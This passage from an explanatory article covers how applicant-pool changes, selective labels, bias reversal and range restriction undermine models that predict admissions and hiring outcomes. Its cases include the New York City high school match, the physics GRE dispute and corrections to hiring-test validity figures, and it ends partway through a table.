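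Selecting people who have to work as a group is harder still. Dong and colleagues give the example of a music department whose director wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and otherwise picks the most talented players. Few cellists audition, so the director accepts all of them, rejects some violinists, and fills the remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applied, the results of three other applicants would change. The director would accept her along with a violinist who would otherwise have been rejected, and two bassists would lose their places.

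If the director wants string trios of violin, viola and cello, one new cellist can change the decisions for five other applicants. The cellist completes a trio with a violinist and a violist who had been rejected, and the three of them replace three players who had been accepted. In general, a newcomer who completes a group of n brings in n − 1 rejected applicants and pushes out n accepted ones, which makes 2n − 1 changes, or seven for a quartet.

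A new applicant can change other applicants' results without being admitted. For example, a university might admit a student for an unusual interest but take nobody with that interest once a second such student applies. The original student loses a place and somebody else gains one, so two decisions change. If one extra application replaces the entire accepted group of q students, 2q decisions change, which is the highest possible instability.

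### The New York City test

The proofs cover every conceivable pool, and a model that fails on some of them may still do well on real ones. To test this on real pools, Dong and colleagues used records of 58,500 students from 2021 and 57,331 from 2022 in New York City, where eighth-grade students rank high school programmes and a central algorithm matches each student to one of them. They considered 573 programmes that took students in both years, but studied only the 199 that also turned someone away in both, since an applicant's result doesn't depend on the others where there is room for everyone.

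The programmes fill their seats in four ways. Some take part in Diversity in Admissions, a city initiative that gives certain groups of students priority for some of those seats.

| Type of programme | How it ranks applicants | Variability | Programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened or open | One ranking, by priority and lottery number, with grades as well if screened | 1 | 75 |
| Screened or open, with diversity places | One ranking with eligible students first, and one ordinary ranking | 2 | 20 |
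| Educational option | Separate rankings that favour low, middle and high grades | 3 | 99 |
| Educational option, with diversity places | A ranking for each combination of grade band and diversity status | 6 | 5 |

All four have an instability of 1. To test other values, the researchers added three invented rules. Two have no limit on places and accept anyone whose lottery number is good enough, so their instability is 0. The third tries to accept equal numbers of students with high and low grades and has an instability of 5.

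The researchers trained on simulated decisions instead of the city's actual ones, because programmes can change their rules between years. Their simulator applied the 2022 rules to the real applicant pools, and its results matched 98.8% of actual outcomes in 2022 and 91.5% in 2021, when some programmes handled grades differently. The simulator also let them try every type of rule at every programme, so that the most selective programmes didn't all have the same rule.

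For each programme and rule, they trained a logistic regression model on the 2021 applicants and their simulated results. They chose features to suit the rule, so that the model could learn the 2021 results almost perfectly. They then replaced 2021 applicants with 2022 applicants, a tenth of the pool at a time, and ran the rule again on each mixed pool. They kept the share of accepted applicants constant and compared the rule's results with the model's top q, averaging over ten random draws.

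Accuracy stayed roughly constant as the pool changed under the rules with no limit on places. It fell under rules with an instability of 1, and fell more steeply under rules with an instability of 5. (Two sentences in the paper's results section reverse this relationship, but the abstract and appendix are both consistent with the direction given here.) Among the rules with an instability of 1, accuracy barely fell for single rankings and fell more for rules with higher variability, though the difference between three rankings and six was small.

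The best evidence that the pool is responsible comes from the 2021 applicants who remained in the mixed pools. The model had trained on these applicants and their files had not changed, but its accuracy on them also fell because the newcomers changed the correct predictions for them. Under ordinary covariate shift, the model's accuracy on familiar cases would stay the same, and its average accuracy would fall only because unfamiliar cases made up more of the total.

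The pattern also appeared when the researchers swapped the two years. In another check, they generated artificial applicants and drew the training and test pools from the same population. Accuracy still dropped substantially for the more unstable and variable rules, which suggests that chance differences between one year's applicants and the next can be enough to reduce accuracy.

Screened programmes were an exception. Because they use a single ranking, they should be the easiest to predict, and with logistic regression they were, but accuracy fell sharply with fixed cut-offs or boosted decision trees. More than half of students had reached the top grade band in 2022, so lottery numbers had to separate many tied applicants. Logistic regression always gives a slightly better lottery number a slightly better score, while decision trees tend to group similar numbers together. Grade inflation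 reduced the accuracy of these models more than the differences in variability did.

The experiment removes almost every other reason for a prediction to fail. The rules stay fixed, the model gets the information the rules use, and no human reads an essay. The results are therefore good evidence that changes in the pool alone can reduce accuracy. They cannot show how much of the error in holistic college admissions or in hiring comes from the pool, because unrecorded information and inconsistent readers may matter more there. A college that wants enough engineers, oboists and students from distant states probably follows a rule with high instability, but the study measured no such college, and its only rule with an instability above 1 was invented.

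Average accuracy can also hide a high error rate among the people closest to the cut-off. Suppose a college accepts the top 1,000 of 10,000 applicants. The next year the same 10,000 apply again, along with 200 newcomers who are all strong enough to get in. A model that repeats last year's decisions correctly predicts the results of 98% of the original applicants. But of the 1,000 it expects to be accepted, 200, or one in five, are rejected. All 200 are near the cut-off, where an estimate would be most useful.

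### Tools that estimate an applicant's chances

A chance calculator trained on past decisions has the same weakness, because a 65% estimate assumes a pool much like the ones it was trained on. It can still be useful, since applicants often misjudge their own chances. *Personalized Advising for College Match* (Ye, 2022) reports a large field experiment in a centralised admissions system where such misjudgements were common. Personalised advice substantially improved students' access to college, and machine-learning predictions reduced the work of producing the advice. A calculator would represent its uncertainty better if it estimated the chance for several plausible pools and showed the range. Dong and colleagues suggest developing methods to measure this kind of uncertainty.

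A public selection rule does not have to be learned from past decisions. Since the 2024–25 cycle, New York City has used simulations to show applicants whether their chance at each programme is high, medium or low. According to NYC Public Schools' *Chances of an Offer*, economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times, with small changes each time to reflect natural variation in applications. For every combination of student characteristics, they counted how many of the runs produced an offer. "High" means about a 99% chance and "low" about 1%, while roughly half of applicants with a "medium" chance should get an offer.

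The simulation's estimates can be this close to certainty partly because it uses each applicant's lottery number. When a grade group at a screened programme has more applicants than seats, NYC Public Schools makes offers at random within the group, so many close cases depend on the lottery number.

Each run includes all the competing applicants, so the simulation handles limited places correctly, but it works only if the rule is known. The city shows no estimates for programmes that select by audition or by their own assessment, the programmes most like a selective college. Dong and colleagues point out that such programmes may need a machine-learning component, which would bring back the original problem.

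A simulation also needs the right number of seats. In its first year, the tool showed wrong chances for two popular Manhattan schools because its seat numbers were incorrect, as Chalkbeat's *NYC extends high school application deadline after tech glitch* (2024) reported. Officials discovered the mistake just before the application deadline. They emailed about 1,600 families and extended the deadline citywide.

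The simulated pools are variations on last year's, but the estimates can themselves change where people apply. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated what would happen if the city recommended nearby, high-performing programmes to students with a "high" chance of getting in. When 20% of the students in the simulation added a recommended programme to the top of their list, the acceptance rate for "high" applicants fell below 80% at seven of the 56 programmes. When half of the students added one, the rate fell below 80% at 15 programmes.

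Chiang and colleagues then limited how many students could receive a recommendation for each programme. In the simulation with 20% take-up, the limits cut recommendations from 26,325 to 16,175, but the number of students who got into a recommended programme rose from 1,597 to 1,744. Fewer students were competing for the same popular places, so more of the recommendations led to an offer.

The city tried the method in autumn 2025 by emailing recommendations to the families of 444 students, and no student was rejected by a recommended programme. This is weak evidence that the limits prevent crowding, because only 16.4% of the students, or about 73, listed a recommended programme. So few extra applications, spread over as many as 15 programmes, would probably have caused little crowding even without the limits.

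### Hiring records and audits

An employer's records combine many applicant pools, one for each vacancy. If three people apply for one job and 300 for another, the person hired from the three gets the label 1 and the runner-up among the 300 gets 0, even if the runner-up was much stronger. A model trained on all the vacancies together will learn from those labels as if the two had competed for the same job.

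A partial remedy is to model each vacancy as a choice among its own applicants. If applicant i has the score sᵢ and m people apply for one job, a standard formula for the chance that i gets it is

P(i hired) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ)]

where exp is the exponential function, which makes every score positive. If two applicants have equal scores, each has a 50% chance. If eight more with the same score apply, the chance falls to 10%, although nobody's score has changed. The formula still relies on a single order of merit, so it suits an employer filling one job better than one building a team.

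Limited places also complicate audits for discrimination. Economists have tested for discrimination by modelling the probability of admission, and Dong and colleagues note that such models were important in the Supreme Court case against Harvard. An auditor can include group membership as a feature and check whether it changes the predicted chance of admission for otherwise similar applicants. But if the auditor combines several years of data, a change in the applicant pool can look like bias.

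If 100 people with a grade of 89 applied each year to the school whose cut-off rose from 88 to 91, all of them would get in the first year and none the second. Suppose 80 of the first year's applicants and 20 of the second year's belonged to group A, and the rest to group B. The combined records would then show that the school accepted 80% of the group A applicants with this grade and only 20% of those in group B, although it ignored group membership. The gap would disappear if the auditor compared applicants only within the same year and programme.

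Even within one year, an auditor cannot measure the total harm by correcting one file at a time. Suppose a school has ten places and wrongly takes five points off every woman's score. It accepts ten men who scored 80 and rejects 15 women who earned 82 but were marked down to 77. If the auditor corrects only one woman's score, she gets in, so testing each woman separately this way suggests that the penalty kept out 15. To find the real number, the auditor has to correct every score and rerun the selection, which admits only ten of the women because there are only ten places.

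## What can be learned from records that omit the rejected applicants' outcomes?

Researchers call the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalized it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have returned for trial.

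### The missing term

Let Y be 1 if an applicant would succeed once accepted and 0 if not. As before, X stands for the recorded features and D for the decision. The selector wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the success rate of everyone with features X. A model trained on past hires or students estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the success rate of only the accepted applicants with those features. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe this as the answer to a different question, which is how often people with these features succeed when a human has already predicted that they will.

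The two quantities are related as follows:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)

The records supply every term except the last one, the success rate of the rejected applicants. Rearranging gives the model's error:

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X) = P(D = 0 | X) × [P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0)]

The error equals the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the difference in success rates between accepted and rejected applicants whose files look the same. It is therefore largest when a selector rejects most applicants and is good at spotting promise that the file doesn't show.

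The error disappears under two conditions. First, the selector used no relevant unrecorded information, so among people with the same file, the decision was unrelated to how they would turn out. Information is relevant only if it affects the decision and helps predict the outcome. An interviewer who prefers tall applicants does not distort the records if height has no bearing on the work. Second, every kind of applicant had some chance of being accepted, a condition called overlap. Without overlap, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) is undefined for some values of X. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove that when both conditions hold, the records are enough to determine which combinations of accuracy and fairness are achievable. When they place no restrictions on how people were selected, they can only narrow down the possibilities.

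### Familiar and unfamiliar colleges

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, half from colleges it knows well and half from colleges it doesn't. It hires 200 people from the familiar colleges without further screening. It asks applicants from the unfamiliar colleges for a work sample and hires only the 50 whose samples are outstanding. The employer doesn't record the work samples, so the only feature in its database is whether an applicant's college is familiar.

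| | Familiar colleges | Unfamiliar colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would succeed if hired | 300 (60%) | 150 (30%) |
| Hired | 200 | 50 |
| Hired and succeeded | 120 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
| Rejected, but would have succeeded | 180 of 300 (60%) | 110 of 450 (24%) |

A model trained on these hires predicts that 60% of applicants from familiar colleges and 80% of those from unfamiliar ones would succeed. The true rates are 60% and 30%. The prediction for familiar colleges is right because the 200 hires from them were typical of that group's applicants. The prediction for unfamiliar colleges is 50 points too high because the employer rejected nine in ten of those applicants, and the success rate of those it rejected was 56 points lower than that of those it hired.

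If the employer used this model to fill 250 jobs from a similar pool, the model would choose only people from unfamiliar colleges, and nobody would look at their work samples. About 75 of the 250 would succeed, compared with 160 under the old method.

The developer cannot detect the mistake with the usual test on held-out data, because the held-out people are also hires. One standard measure is squared error, where lower is better. For each person, the developer squares the difference between the predicted chance and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), then averages the squares over everyone.

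| Model | Prediction for familiar | Prediction for unfamiliar | Error among hired people | Error among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the hires | 60% | 80% | 0.224 | 0.350 |
| Uses the true rates | 60% | 30% | 0.274 | 0.225 |

A developer who compared the two models on hired people would pick the wrong one and greatly overestimate its accuracy. Testing on a million hired people would make the 0.224 figure more precise but would not correct either mistake.

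The same problem occurs in lending and medicine. Research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that testing lending models on approved borrowers systematically misstates the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Medical researchers have studied the problem as verification bias since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they suspect are ill, so studies limited to those patients can misjudge how well a cheaper test works.

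De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated the problem with calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and only the investigated reports have data on whether the child was later placed outside the home. The researchers altered the data so that workers correctly screened out every report except those very likely to be investigated. A model trained on the remaining outcomes gave poor predictions for many of the reports that workers had confidently screened out, but the researchers could see these errors only after adding those reports to the test set. The problem was much smaller in the unaltered data, because workers were almost certain to screen out only a few reports. Selective colleges and employers probably resemble the altered data more closely, because they are almost certain to reject many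 of their applicants.

### Recording the work sample

Entering the work samples in the database would remove the hidden factor, because the employer's choice among the unfamiliar applicants would then depend only on recorded information. The 80% success rate would be correct for the 50 with outstanding samples. But the records would still contain no success rate for the other 450, because the employer hired none of them.

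The software will still predict a success rate for those 450, based on patterns in the other records. Suppose the employer also collected samples from the familiar applicants, and that hires with outstanding samples succeeded 85% of the time and the rest 55%. A model that adds separate effects for college and sample would subtract that 30-point difference from 80% and predict 50% for an unfamiliar applicant without an outstanding sample. If the sample had made no difference among the familiar hires, the model would predict 80%. The true figure is 24%, but the records contain no outcomes that would show either prediction to be wrong.

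*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme case in which everyone accepted has the same feature and succeeds, so training pushes the model's one adjustable number to its upper limit.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that we should expect a lack of overlap with selective labels, because outcomes are never observed for people whom every selector would reject. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so training data limited to released defendants may include none of them.

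It is also hard to satisfy both conditions at once. If the file contains everything the selector used, and the selector is consistent, then applicants with identical files always get the same decision, so there is no overlap. Both conditions can hold only if decisions vary for reasons unrelated to the applicants' prospects. A lottery makes decisions vary in this way, and a change in the applicant pool can too. For example, the school whose cut-off rose from 88 to 91 will have outcomes for students with an average of 89, but only from the first year.

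### How selective labels differ from other data problems

The example has no label bias. Every recorded success is real, so more careful ratings would not help. In practice, label bias and selective labels often occur together. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) describes a university where discrimination distorts students' grades and the university sees those grades only for the students it admitted.

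The example does include covariate shift, since familiar colleges supplied 80% of the hires but only half of the applicants. But giving more weight to the hires from unfamiliar colleges, until they counted for half, would raise the estimated success rate for the whole pool from 64% to 70%, further from the true rate of 45%. Reweighting would work if covariate shift were the only problem, but here the hires from unfamiliar colleges do not represent the applicants from those colleges.

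Rejected applicants' outcomes are missing because somebody tried to predict them and acted on the prediction. In ordinary missing data, the gaps often have little to do with the missing values. For example, if a computer fault erased a random tenth of employees' ratings, the remaining ratings would still be representative.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that exist only if the person is accepted. Whether an untested patient has a disease is a hidden label, because a doctor could still check. A rejected applicant's label is of the second kind, since there is no first-year grade at the college to find.

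### When prejudice makes a group look better

People often say "bias in, bias out", meaning that a model trained on a prejudiced selector's records will inherit the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that the opposite can happen. They call it bias reversal, and their proof requires three conditions:

- The records contain outcomes only for accepted people.
- The selector judges everyone's prospects correctly but demands more from one group.
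- The selector uses information that the records leave out.

Let U be the unrecorded information, and let R be 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The selector accepts an applicant if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τ × R

where c is the ordinary standard and τ is the extra amount demanded from the disadvantaged group. As τ rises, fewer members of the group get in, but those who do have better prospects. A model trained on their outcomes therefore predicts a higher success rate for the whole group.

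For example, suppose two groups of applicants have identical files, but an interviewer can tell that the chances of success in each group are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, with an average of 50%. The interviewer accepts anyone above 50% from one group, and 65% of those hires succeed. The interviewer requires at least 70% from the other group, and 75% of those hires succeed. A model trained only on the hires' outcomes will overrate both groups, but it will favour the group that had to meet the higher threshold.

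This does not make the model accurate or fair. Rambachan and Roth point out that the predictions for the disadvantaged group move further from the truth as prejudice increases, even though the errors help that group. Conversely, if a college sets a lower standard for a group to admit more of its members, its records will make that group look weaker than it would under an equal standard.

The result also depends on the target. Rambachan and Roth prove that a model inherits the prejudice if it predicts the selector's decision, or if the developer counts every rejected applicant as a failure. The records from the familiar and unfamiliar colleges show how much the choice matters:

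| What the model predicts | Trained on | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The 250 hires | 60% | 80% |
| Being hired | All 1,000 applicants | 40% | 10% |
| Being hired and succeeding | All 1,000 applicants | 24% | 8% |
| True success rate | – | 60% | 30% |

Knowing only that an employer was prejudiced isn't enough to tell which group its model will favour. That also depends on how prejudiced the employer was. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares a model that predicts success with one that predicts hiring, and finds a level of prejudice above which the success model scores an applicant higher than the hiring model does.

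Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records of police searches in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Being searched stands in for being hired, and finding contraband stands in for success. They treated the officers' stated reasons for a stop as the unrecorded information and deleted searches to simulate different levels of prejudice against Black people. As the simulated prejudice rose, a model trained to predict contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained on the other two targets put more. The effect can therefore appear with real features and limited data. But because they simulated the prejudice, the test doesn't show how often real records have this pattern.

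The result also requires the model's inputs to include group membership or features that reveal it. Without that information, the difference in the groups' average scores may move in either direction.

A different kind of prejudice can make a model biased against the same group as the selector. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires only women who interviewed badly. If interviews predict performance, the women he hires will do worse than women in general, and a model trained on his records will underrate women. Bias reversal therefore depends on the selector still preferring the strongest members of the group he is prejudiced against.

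The proofs also assume unlimited data, so they don't cover a group that is too rare in the records for a model to learn much about it. Suppose the employer had hired only five people from unfamiliar colleges and four had succeeded. The recorded rate would still be 80%, but its standard error would be 18 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 familiar hires. A fitting method like GRADE's might well drop the type of college from the model, which would then judge everyone by patterns among the familiar hires. If familiar applicants show their ability through internships and unfamiliar applicants through paid jobs, five people are too few for the model to learn how well a paid job predicts success, so it would score good unfamiliar applicants too low.

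### The dispute over the GRE

Selection can also make a useful admissions test look useless. This possibility is central to a long dispute over the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), standardised tests for applicants to US graduate programmes. The GRE includes a general test, with quantitative and verbal sections, and a separate physics test.

In another example with invented figures, 400 people apply to physics PhD programmes. High scores and strong research experience are equally common among them and unrelated to each other, and each raises the chance of finishing by 30 percentage points.

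| Applicant's strengths | Applicants | Would finish | Admitted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score and strong research | 100 | 80% | Top programme |
| High score only | 100 | 50% | Second programme |
| Strong research only | 100 | 50% | Second programme |
| Neither | 100 | 20% | Nobody |

Among all applicants, 65% of those with high scores would finish, compared with 35% of those with low scores. But this difference would not appear in either programme's own records. Everyone in the top programme has a high score, so there are no low scorers to compare them with. This is range restriction, in which selection leaves too little variation in a feature to show its effect.

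Scores vary widely in the second programme, but high and low scorers finish equally often because all the low scorers have strong research experience. This is collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both affect, as scores and research experience both affect admission here. Among people with the same value of the collider, the two variables can be related even if they are unrelated among people in general. This can also happen with traits that vary continuously. If two unrelated traits follow a normal distribution and a programme admits everyone whose total is above average, the correlation between the traits among admitted students is about −0.47.

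If the second programme trained a model on its own students' scores, the model would give scores no weight. It would predict a 50% chance of finishing for applicants with neither strength, when only 20% of them would finish.

In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, Small (2017) simulated admissions using two unrelated traits that each explained a quarter of the variation in students' performance. Programmes admitted the top 23% of students. Among those admitted, the correlation between a trait and performance could be very low or negative, depending on the admission rule. It can turn negative when a committee gives a test too much weight, because low scorers then need exceptional strengths elsewhere to get in.

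*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022) discusses a possible real example of this pattern, a study of science and engineering PhD students at four leading state universities. The men who dropped out averaged 742 out of 800 on the quantitative section, while those who finished averaged 723. Almost nobody in these programmes had a low score, so the comparison provides very little evidence about how low scorers would do.

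The physics dispute began with *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl and colleagues, 2019). The study used logistic regression to predict who would finish among 3,962 students who started at 24 US physics PhD programmes between 2000 and 2010. The model included undergraduate grades, GRE scores, demographic features and each programme's rank, grouped into three tiers. Undergraduate grades predicted completion in all four groups analysed, the GRE quantitative score in two, and the GRE physics score in none. Among US students, those at the 90th percentile on the physics test were only 7 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th. On the quantitative test, the difference was 9 points for men and 12 for women.

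About a quarter of physics PhD programmes advertised a minimum score of around 700 on the physics test. Women were 20% of US test takers but only 11% of those who scored above 700. If the test doesn't help identify who will finish, that cut-off keeps women out for little benefit.

M. B. Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, objected in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019), which *Science Advances* published as a comment in 2020. Weissman argued that including the tier created collider bias because it meant comparing students whom similarly ranked programmes had chosen. Weissman also criticised the study for range restriction, for including test scores that overlap with one another, and for not clearly distinguishing between failing to detect an effect and showing that there is none.

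In *Response to comment on "Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria"*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) fitted a new model without the tiers. The physics score had a coefficient of 0.0058 (standard error 0.0031), close to their original 0.005, and they concluded that collider bias was not a concern. But the new model measured each student's score against the average in the same programme, so it still compared students only with others admitted to that programme and can't rule out bias caused by admission.

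The new estimate is also too imprecise to show that the physics test has little value. The coefficient is the change in the log of the odds of finishing for each percentile point. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile multiplies the estimated odds by about 1.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from just under 1 to about 2.6, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a more than doubling of the odds.

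Each side is partly right about range restriction. The reply compares the middle half of the students in the study with the middle half of everyone who took the test and planned to study physics. On the physics test, the middle half spans 43 percentile points among the students and 49 among the test takers, so there was little restriction. On the quantitative test, it spans 10 points among the students and 22 among the test takers. The students' quantitative range is therefore less than half of the full one, although Miller and colleagues describe it as about two-thirds. A wide range of physics scores also does not rule out collider bias, as the second programme in the example shows.

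Physics and quantitative scores also had a correlation of 0.55, which makes it somewhat harder to separate their effects in a model that includes both. Miller and colleagues replied that this overlap was well within accepted limits. By their figures, it raised the standard error for the physics score by a factor of about 1.4. They also compared models using a measure of fit that penalises extra features, and they count a difference of six points or more as substantial. For the full set of students, a model with undergraduate grades but no GRE scores was 7.6 points worse than the published model. The GRE scores together therefore seem to help predict who finishes, even among admitted students, although undergraduate grades alone gave the best model for US women.

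Weissman (2023), in *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change"*, cites a reanalysis from *Invalid Methods and False Answers* that found a much larger effect. Among US students with the same undergraduate grades, those at the 90th percentile on both the physics and quantitative tests had at least three times the odds of finishing as those at the 10th percentile on both. Tripling the odds would, for example, raise a 50% chance of finishing to 75%.

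The most useful evidence comes from programmes that ignored the scores when they admitted students, but there isn't much of it. In *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019) studied a biomedical programme at Vanderbilt University that recruited students from under-represented groups. The programme collected GRE scores but did not consult them, and its students ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile. The scores did not predict how well students did. Weissman replies that the sample had only 32 students and that the field is less quantitative than physics. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Weissman points to a 1993 study of 138 psychology graduate students that also avoided this selection problem. It found correlations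 of 0.55 to 0.70 between GRE scores and how well students learned and used quantitative methods.

These two studies measured different outcomes, which may explain part of their disagreement. Verostek, Miller and Zwickl, in *Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (2021), note that earlier research consistently found that general GRE scores predict graduate grades better than they predict who finishes a PhD. Many students who leave do so for reasons that no test measures, such as a conflict with a supervisor. The GRE could therefore be a good guide to who will pass the first-year courses but a poor guide to who will finish. Neither study tested physics applicants, so it is still unknown how well the physics test predicts completion among all applicants.

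## How can a screening model be tested when the rejected have no outcomes?

Any test of a screening model has to account for the rejected applicants, whose outcomes are missing. The easiest methods use existing records and make assumptions about how those applicants would have done. Other methods need fewer assumptions because they use existing randomness in who gets accepted or introduce some.

### Correcting a correlation

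Psychologists usually express a selection test's validity as the correlation between its scores and later performance. Among hires this correlation, r, tends to be too low, because of the range restriction that complicated the GRE studies. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range*, give the standard correction, which Thorndike published in 1949:

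corrected r = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here u is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of hires' scores. If r is 0.20 and u is 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √1.05, or about 0.29.

The formula assumes that performance rises with the score in a straight line and that the scatter around the line is equally wide at every score. The line and scatter found among hires then apply to all applicants. If hires' performance has a variance of 1, the score explains r² of it and the scatter makes up the other 1 − r². Among applicants, the explained part grows to r²u² while the scatter stays the same. The correlation is the square root of the explained share of the variance, which gives the formula.

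The formula also assumes that the employer selected on this score alone. In the physics example, high and low scorers in the second programme finished at the same rate, so r was 0. The formula then returns 0 for any value of u, even though scores did predict completion among all applicants.

Pfaffel and colleagues give a longer formula for selection on something other than the test score, which requires a record of whatever the selector used. An alternative is multiple imputation, which fills in each missing outcome several times with plausible values, calculates the correlation in each completed data set and averages the results. In their simulations, the two approaches were equally accurate when selection used the test score alone, and imputation was more precise when selection used another score. But the simulated selectors always used a recorded score.

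Some medical schools come close to selecting only on recorded scores. *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany* had outcomes for only 22.7% of applicants, but both correction methods could be used because the school had selected on an entrance test and school grades. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, point out that a good result on one measure can then compensate for a poor one on the other, which further lowers the test's correlation with outcomes among admitted students. When a committee reads essays or an interviewer goes by impressions, there are no such scores to use in a correction.

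### The revision of the validity figures

Psychologists have changed their beliefs about hiring tests because of changes in how much to correct the figures. For more than 20 years, the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett and his co-authors revised them in 2022. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the revision and adds two updates.

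| Selection method | 1998 | 2022 | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | |
| Scored questionnaire about the applicant's past | 0.35 | 0.38 | |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Assessment centre (simulated work tasks) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | |

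Researchers also correct these figures for noise in performance ratings by dividing r by the square root of the ratings' reliability, meaning how well two raters agree about the same employee. Raters agree less about managers than Sackett and colleagues first assumed (0.46 instead of 0.60), which explains the updated figure for assessment centres.

Most of the disagreement is about u. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants and waits to see how those it hires perform. In a concurrent study, it tests people who already work there. About 80% of the studies are concurrent, but only predictive studies have applicants' scores, so earlier researchers took u from those and applied it to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that this corrected far too much, because the employers in concurrent studies had not used the test to hire their workers.

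The value of u depends heavily on which measure the employer uses to select applicants. If scores follow a normal distribution and an employer hires the top 10% on the test itself, u is about 2.4. If it hires the top 10% on a different measure that correlates 0.5 with the test, u is only about 1.1. Sackett and colleagues therefore make no correction when they have no sound basis for estimating u.

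In *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, the psychologists Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran object that the range can also shrink when employers dismiss poor performers and promote the best, and when top candidates turn down offers. Ones and Viswesvaran, like Oh and colleagues, also reject the premise that values of u from predictive studies don't apply to concurrent ones. Sackett and colleagues answer in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that their position follows from the standard formulas. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they add that they do favour correcting when the necessary information exists.

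The critics are right that making no correction amounts to assuming u = 1, so some of the new figures are probably too low. But correcting for range restriction can hardly bring the figure for cognitive ability back up to the old 0.51. In 113 studies from this century, the average uncorrected correlation was 0.16. Correcting for noisy ratings, with a reliability of 0.60, raises it to 0.21. For the formula above to raise that to 0.51, u would have to be 2.8. It would be lower than that even if every employer had hired the top 10% on the test and looked at nothing else.

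The argument continues. *Range Restriction Corrections in Personnel Selection* (Le, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new method for indirect restriction, and Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). The argument also has practical consequences. Dropping the ability test from a set of six selection methods lowers their combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

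Many screening models are an exception to the advice against correcting for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues warn that restriction can be large when a new tool closely resembles the one used to select current employees. A model trained to imitate an employer's past decisions fits that description, so testing it on current staff may badly understate its validity. They also report that comparable evidence has not yet accumulated for newer tools, such as automated scoring of essays and video interviews.

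### Weighting the hires

Inverse-propensity weighting does not assume a straight-line relationship. It estimates each applicant's chance of being hired, called the propensity, and weights each hire to represent similar applicants. Suppose 100 applicants have a referral and a 50% chance of being hired, and another 100 have no referral and a 10% chance.

| | Hired | Succeeded | Each hire stands for | Estimated successes if all were hired |
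|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 50 | 40 | 2 applicants | 80 |
| No referral | 10 | 4 | 10 applicants | 40 |

Of the 60 hires, 44 (73%) succeeded, but the weighted estimate of the success rate for all 200 applicants is 60%. The same weights can correct a correlation or a model's average error.

The method requires overlap and no relevant unrecorded information, the two conditions from the previous section. It also becomes unstable when propensities are small. A hire who had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hired counts as a thousand people, so one unusual employee can determine the result.

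In *Inverse Propensity Weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, researchers at Amazon (Bakhos, Elíasdóttir and colleagues) tried to control this instability by capping the largest weights, then rescaling all the weights to average 1. They compared this version with older corrections on three simulated applicant pools. In the first, the straight-line assumption holds. In the second, the assessment works for a well-qualified minority but is unrelated to performance among the poorly qualified majority, few of whom get hired. In the third, the two groups differ in average performance as well, and the correlation among hires is too low. The table shows the average error in the estimated correlation with 100,000 candidates.

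| Method | Straight line holds | Score fails for most applicants | Correlation too low among hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.020 | 0.122 | −0.151 |
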